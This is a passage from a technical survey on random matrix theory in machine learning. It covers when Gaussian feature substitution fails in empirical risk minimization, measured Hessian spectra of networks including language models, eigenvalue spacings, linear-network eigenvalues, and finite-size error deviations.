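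Most projections are nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Suppose the features are independent random signs and $\theta$ has length 1. The excess kurtosis of $x\cdot\theta$, which is zero for a Gaussian, is then $-2\sum_j\theta_j^4$. It is $-0.002$ if $\theta$ is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates. If $\theta$ lies along one coordinate, the projection is itself a random sign and the excess kurtosis is $-2$. Hu and Lu therefore had to prove that no coordinate of the fitted parameter is too large. In *Universality of empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2022) instead assume that projections are nearly Gaussian uniformly over a set of parameters that contains the minimizer.

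*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) explains that the error of ridge regression reduces to traces of the feature matrix, so for the squared loss it is enough that the spectrum is universal. For other losses, the curvature weights $\ell''(x\cdot\theta,y)$ depend on the whole distribution of the projections $x\cdot\theta$, so non-Gaussian projections can change both the Hessian's bulk and the error.

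### When the substitution fails

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 50 samples and 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution. The labels are linear in the features plus noise, and the loss is a mixture of squared and absolute error. With purely squared error, Gaussian features give the right test error even though the model's predictions are visibly non-Gaussian, but they give the wrong test error once the loss includes some absolute error. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) also identifies the squared loss as the key to universality for classifiers.

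The prediction on a new sample $x$ splits into two parts:

$$x\cdot\hat\theta\;\approx\;x\cdot\mu+\tau Z,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $\hat\theta$ over training sets and $Z$ is an independent standard Gaussian. The fluctuations of $\hat\theta$ around $\mu$ combine many small contributions, which makes the second part Gaussian. The first part keeps whatever distribution the features have along $\mu$. Training can align $\mu$ with a direction that separates two clusters, for example, and then $x\cdot\mu$ has two peaks.

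Yaakoubi and colleagues derived this formula from an unproved extension of the Gaussian comparison inequality. In November 2026, Zhang, Louart and colleagues proved it in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization* for convex losses with bounded slopes, such as the logistic loss. Their proof covers strongly convex penalties and, under an extra condition on the projections, the lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute coefficients. The equations use the proximal map in the same way as for Gaussian features, but with the true joint distribution of features and labels.

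The main condition on the data is a Poincaré inequality, which means that the variance of any smooth function of a sample is at most a constant times the function's mean squared gradient. Lipschitz functions of Gaussian vectors satisfy it, and these include the outputs of many generative models. The randomly rescaled Gaussian vectors that violate the Marchenko-Pastur law do not satisfy it, because their length varies too much.

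Low-dimensional structure in the labels also breaks the substitution when there is much more data. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study random features with $n$ and $d$ both proportional to $d_0^2$. To see the problem, take all products of pairs of inputs as features. The parameter is then a symmetric matrix $B$, and in its eigenbasis the prediction is

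$$\sum_k b_k\,\frac{G_k^2-1}{\sqrt2},$$

with eigenvalues $b_k$ and independent standard Gaussians $G_k$. If every eigenvalue is small, the sum is nearly Gaussian. If the labels depend on one direction $u$, training aligns $B$ with $uu^\top$ and a single term stays large. That term is negative 68% of the time, whereas a Gaussian with mean zero is negative half the time.

Wen and colleagues show that Gaussian features then give the wrong errors whenever the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic. They recover the correct limit by keeping the few non-Gaussian components and replacing only the rest with Gaussian ones, and simulations with 50 inputs agree with it. When $n$ and $d$ are proportional to $d_0$, all the components can be replaced, because the non-linear part of the features behaves like noise that the fit cannot align with.

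### Measured Hessians

Experiments found outlier eigenvalues in deep networks before any theorem covered such networks. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun reported a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers. Vardan Papyan and others then measured larger vision models between 2018 and 2020 and found roughly as many outliers as classes. Papyan attributes the outliers to the class means, an explanation similar to the theory of Gaussian clusters. For $C$ classes, it predicts $C-1$ large outliers from differences between class means, plus a smaller one along the global mean.

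The recent measurements are for much larger models. They use the Lanczos method, which estimates eigenvalues from Hessian-vector products without storing the Hessian. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear outliers for a trained ResNet-50 image classifier, ranging from 20.5 to 828.6, against a median bulk eigenvalue of 0.0134. But the run used only 128 samples and 10 Lanczos steps, which return at most 10 eigenvalues, so it is weak evidence for the exact number of outliers.

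In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and resolved its spectrum over six orders of magnitude. The spectrum often splits into a head, whose size depends on the vocabulary, and a tail that follows a power law. The head comes mostly from the final layer, which scores each of the 8,192 possible tokens. A language model is a classifier with one class per token, so this extends the older finding about classes. The tail was the same at every batch size tested.

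The model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a Marchenko-Pastur law with equal variances would make the largest eigenvalue only 2.5 times the smallest and would not produce this tail. The wide range must come mainly from unequal variances and curvature weights, which the theory takes as inputs.

Meterez and colleagues also tested how well local curvature predicts training. At each tenth of the run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic based on the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains when we linearize the network in its parameters. The quadratics built at 80% of training or later predicted the decrease in loss to within 10% for at least 5% of the total token budget. The one built at the halfway point failed almost immediately for the two smaller batch sizes.

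Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated spectra for open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. They found that block-diagonal approximations, which ignore curvature between groups of parameters, can have errors as large as the Hessian itself. This matters for the theory because the outlier theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers only one diagonal block at a time. Meterez and colleagues caution that earlier measurements at this scale, which used 10 to 20 Lanczos steps, resolve the tail of the spectrum poorly.

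The signs of the measured Hessian eigenvalues also depend on the choice of data. *HessFormer* (2025) computed Hessians for the Pythia language models, whose training data are public. Negative eigenvalues disappeared when the calculation included more of the training data. On text outside the training data, large negative eigenvalues remained even with more samples, so at least some of the negative curvature there is not sampling noise.

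The eigenvalue clusters may be explainable without randomness. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) attributes them to a nearby, highly symmetric version of the network or the data, where symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be zero or equal to one another. Returning to the original network breaks the symmetry and spreads these eigenvalues into the observed bulk and outliers.

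### Two independent random matrices

For a network with outputs $f_i$, squared loss and residuals $e_i=f_i-y_i$, the Hessian is exactly

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top+\frac1n\sum_i e_i\nabla^2f_i .$$

The product term is positive semidefinite and the residual term vanishes at a perfect fit. Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, treated the two as independent random matrices. The product term follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, with $\alpha$ data points per parameter. The residual term follows the semicircle law with variance $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the loss. Adding the semicircle changes the scalar equation to

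$$m=\left(\frac1{1+m/\alpha}-z-2\epsilon\,m\right)^{-1}.$$

The lower edge of the bulk reaches zero at the critical loss

$$\epsilon_c=\frac1{16}\left[1-\frac{20}\alpha-\frac8{\alpha^2}+\left(1+\frac8\alpha\right)^{3/2}\right].$$

The model predicts that stationary points with loss below $\epsilon_c$ are minima. In units where the average eigenvalue of the product term is 1, $\epsilon_c$ is 0.125 with unlimited data, 0.044 at $\alpha=4$ and zero at $\alpha=1$. Just above $\epsilon_c$, the number of negative eigenvalues grows as the $3/2$ power of the excess loss, because the eigenvalue density rises as the square root of the distance from the edge of the spectrum. Pennington and Bahri's simulations supported this exponent.

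The independence assumption is the model's main weakness. The two terms it treats as independent contain the same data and weights, and in the exact calculations for index models, correlations between weights and projections create outliers. The model's spectrum has no outliers, and its smooth bulk is far from the measured spectra.

### Spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues

Random matrix theory does describe the distances between neighbouring eigenvalues. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, rescaled the eigenvalues so that the average spacing was 1 everywhere. For large symmetric random matrices, the spacing $s$ then has a density close to

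$$\frac{\pi s}2\,e^{-\pi s^2/4},$$

whereas independent points would give $e^{-s}$. The main difference is at small spacings. A spacing below 0.1 has a probability of 0.8% under the first law and 9.5% under the second, because random-matrix eigenvalues repel each other.

They computed every eigenvalue, which limited them to small models.

| Data | Model | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Logistic regression | 7,850 parameters |
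| MNIST digits | Two hidden layers | 9,860 parameters |
| MNIST digits | Three hidden layers | 20,060 parameters |
| CIFAR-10 images | Final layer on ResNet-34 features | Final layer only |
| CIFAR-10 images | Small convolutional network | About a third of the original LeNet |
| Bike rentals | Fully connected regression network | 13 input features |

The eigenvalue spacings matched the random-matrix law in all of these cases, on both training and test data. The overall density never matched the semicircle or the Marchenko-Pastur law. It had outliers and a large peak near zero, and earlier work had found that the bulk fits neither law even after allowing for outliers. The agreement in the spacings appeared only after numerically zero eigenvalues were discarded, and these made up 29% to 40% of the spectrum in the three-layer network.

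Untrained networks gave the same eigenvalue spacings as trained ones, so the spacing law does not reflect what a network has learned. It also cannot predict how sharp a minimum is or where outliers lie. It does support the eigenvalue repulsion used in the counting formulas, which makes clusters of tiny eigenvalues unlikely, but those formulas need a bound that covers extremely rare data sets.

### Exact eigenvalues for deep linear networks

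A network without activation functions computes a linear function, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive eigenvalues of its Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Hessian at a perfect fit. They assume whitened inputs, meaning that the sample covariance is $v$ times the identity. For two layers whose weight matrices have singular values $a_i$ and $b_j$, the eigenvalues are

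$$\lambda_{ij}=v\,(a_i^2+b_j^2).$$

For an MNIST network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, at most $784\times10=7{,}840$ of the 203,264 eigenvalues are non-zero, so most are exactly zero. The published count for this architecture would be 2,560, because it leaves out pairs in which $a_i$ is zero and $b_j$ is not. The paper's formula for the sum of the eigenvalues includes them.

Pairs of this kind also appear in deeper networks. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) proves that under its assumptions the product term of an $L$-layer linear network has exactly two non-zero eigenvalues, one $L$ times the other. The smaller eigenvalue belongs to the pairs with one zero singular value. Depth alone can therefore produce two separate clusters, even when the data has no classes.

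For $L$ layers with matching singular values, Singh and colleagues find that the largest eigenvalue at a perfect fit is

$$\lambda_{\max}=L\,v^{1/L}\,p^{\,1-1/L},$$

where $p$ is the share of the largest class. With four layers and $v=1$, ten equal classes give 0.71, and a class with half the data gives 2.38.

Experiments tested the formulas on 5,000 images each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two-layer networks of width 256 and four-layer networks of width 64. The predictions for the top ten eigenvalues became more accurate as training progressed. Larger classes still gave sharper solutions when the layers started unbalanced, and the pattern was similar with tanh activations. With raw, unwhitened inputs, the theory failed immediately, and sharpness no longer varied consistently with a class's share of the data. Input covariance, which whitening removes, is therefore essential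 to the spectrum.

### How often one data set departs from the limit

The limiting formulas describe typical data sets, and a particular one may be unlucky. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, calculate how unlikely a large departure is for regression without a penalty. The features are independent and have light tails, but the error can still have a heavy one. Averaged over signal and noise of variance 1, the excess error is a fixed bias plus

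$$\frac1n\sum_j\frac1{\lambda_j},$$

where the sum runs over the positive eigenvalues of the sample covariance. One tiny eigenvalue is enough to make this large. An eigenvalue of order $1/n$ adds an amount of order 1, while leaving the limiting spectrum unchanged.

For $\alpha\neq1$ and any fixed $\delta>0$, Zhu and Lu prove that

$$P(\text{error}>\text{limit}+\delta)=\exp\left\{-\tfrac12\left|1-\tfrac1\alpha\right|\,n\log n\,(1+o(1))\right\}.$$

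To leading order, this probability is $n^{-|n-d|/2}$, or $10^{-750}$ for 1,000 samples and 500 features. With a fixed ridge penalty, it is even smaller, at most $e^{-cn^2}$ for some $c>0$, because the penalty limits the effect of small eigenvalues. Large departures are therefore negligible in big problems with $\alpha$ well away from 1.

Very large errors are a real risk when $n$ and $d$ are close. For fixed $n$ and $d$, the probability that the error exceeds a large value $x$ falls like $x^{-(|n-d|+1)/2}$. If $n$ and $d$ differ by 10, doubling $x$ makes such an error about 45 times less likely. If they differ by 1, the probability falls only like $1/x$ and the mean error is infinite. A similar lower bound holds for every linear method that fits noisy labels exactly, so choosing a different interpolating solution does not remove the risk.

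Ordinary fluctuations matter much more often. With independent Gaussian features and $\alpha=2$, the excess error of a single least-squares fit is $\frac1n\sum_jz_j^2/\lambda_j$, where the $z_j$ are independent standard Gaussians that come from the label noise. Its mean is about 1 and its standard deviation is about $2/\sqrt d$.

### How large the dimension must be

The answer depends on the quantity we want to predict.

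| Typical finite-size effect | Scaling | $d=100$ | $d=1{,}000$ | $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative spread in error, one least-squares fit at $\alpha=2$ | $2/\sqrt d$ | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Shift of the largest eigenvalue at a square-root edge | $d^{-2/3}$ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Shift of an extreme eigenvalue at a very thin edge | $1/\log d$ | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The last two rows omit constants. The simulations with 200 inputs and the earlier ones with 250 features suggest that a few hundred dimensions are enough for average errors and the bulk of a spectrum. A single fit needs about a thousand dimensions before its error is reliably within 10% of the limit. An outlier close to its threshold may need several thousand.

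Phase retrieval experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues showed that the high-dimensional limit can be misleading for gradient descent from a random start at every size we can simulate.

Proven error bounds are usually too weak to settle whether the predictions hold in practice. For non-Gaussian features, Zhang, Louart and colleagues bound the distance between the true and predicted distributions by a constant times $n^{-1/8}$, and only for a slightly perturbed problem. This factor is 0.32 at 10,000 samples and reaches 0.1 only at 100 million. Real data add an error that does not disappear as the dimension grows. The Fashion-MNIST predictions of Asgari and colleagues were off in a consistent direction, as we would expect when the features are not Gaussian.
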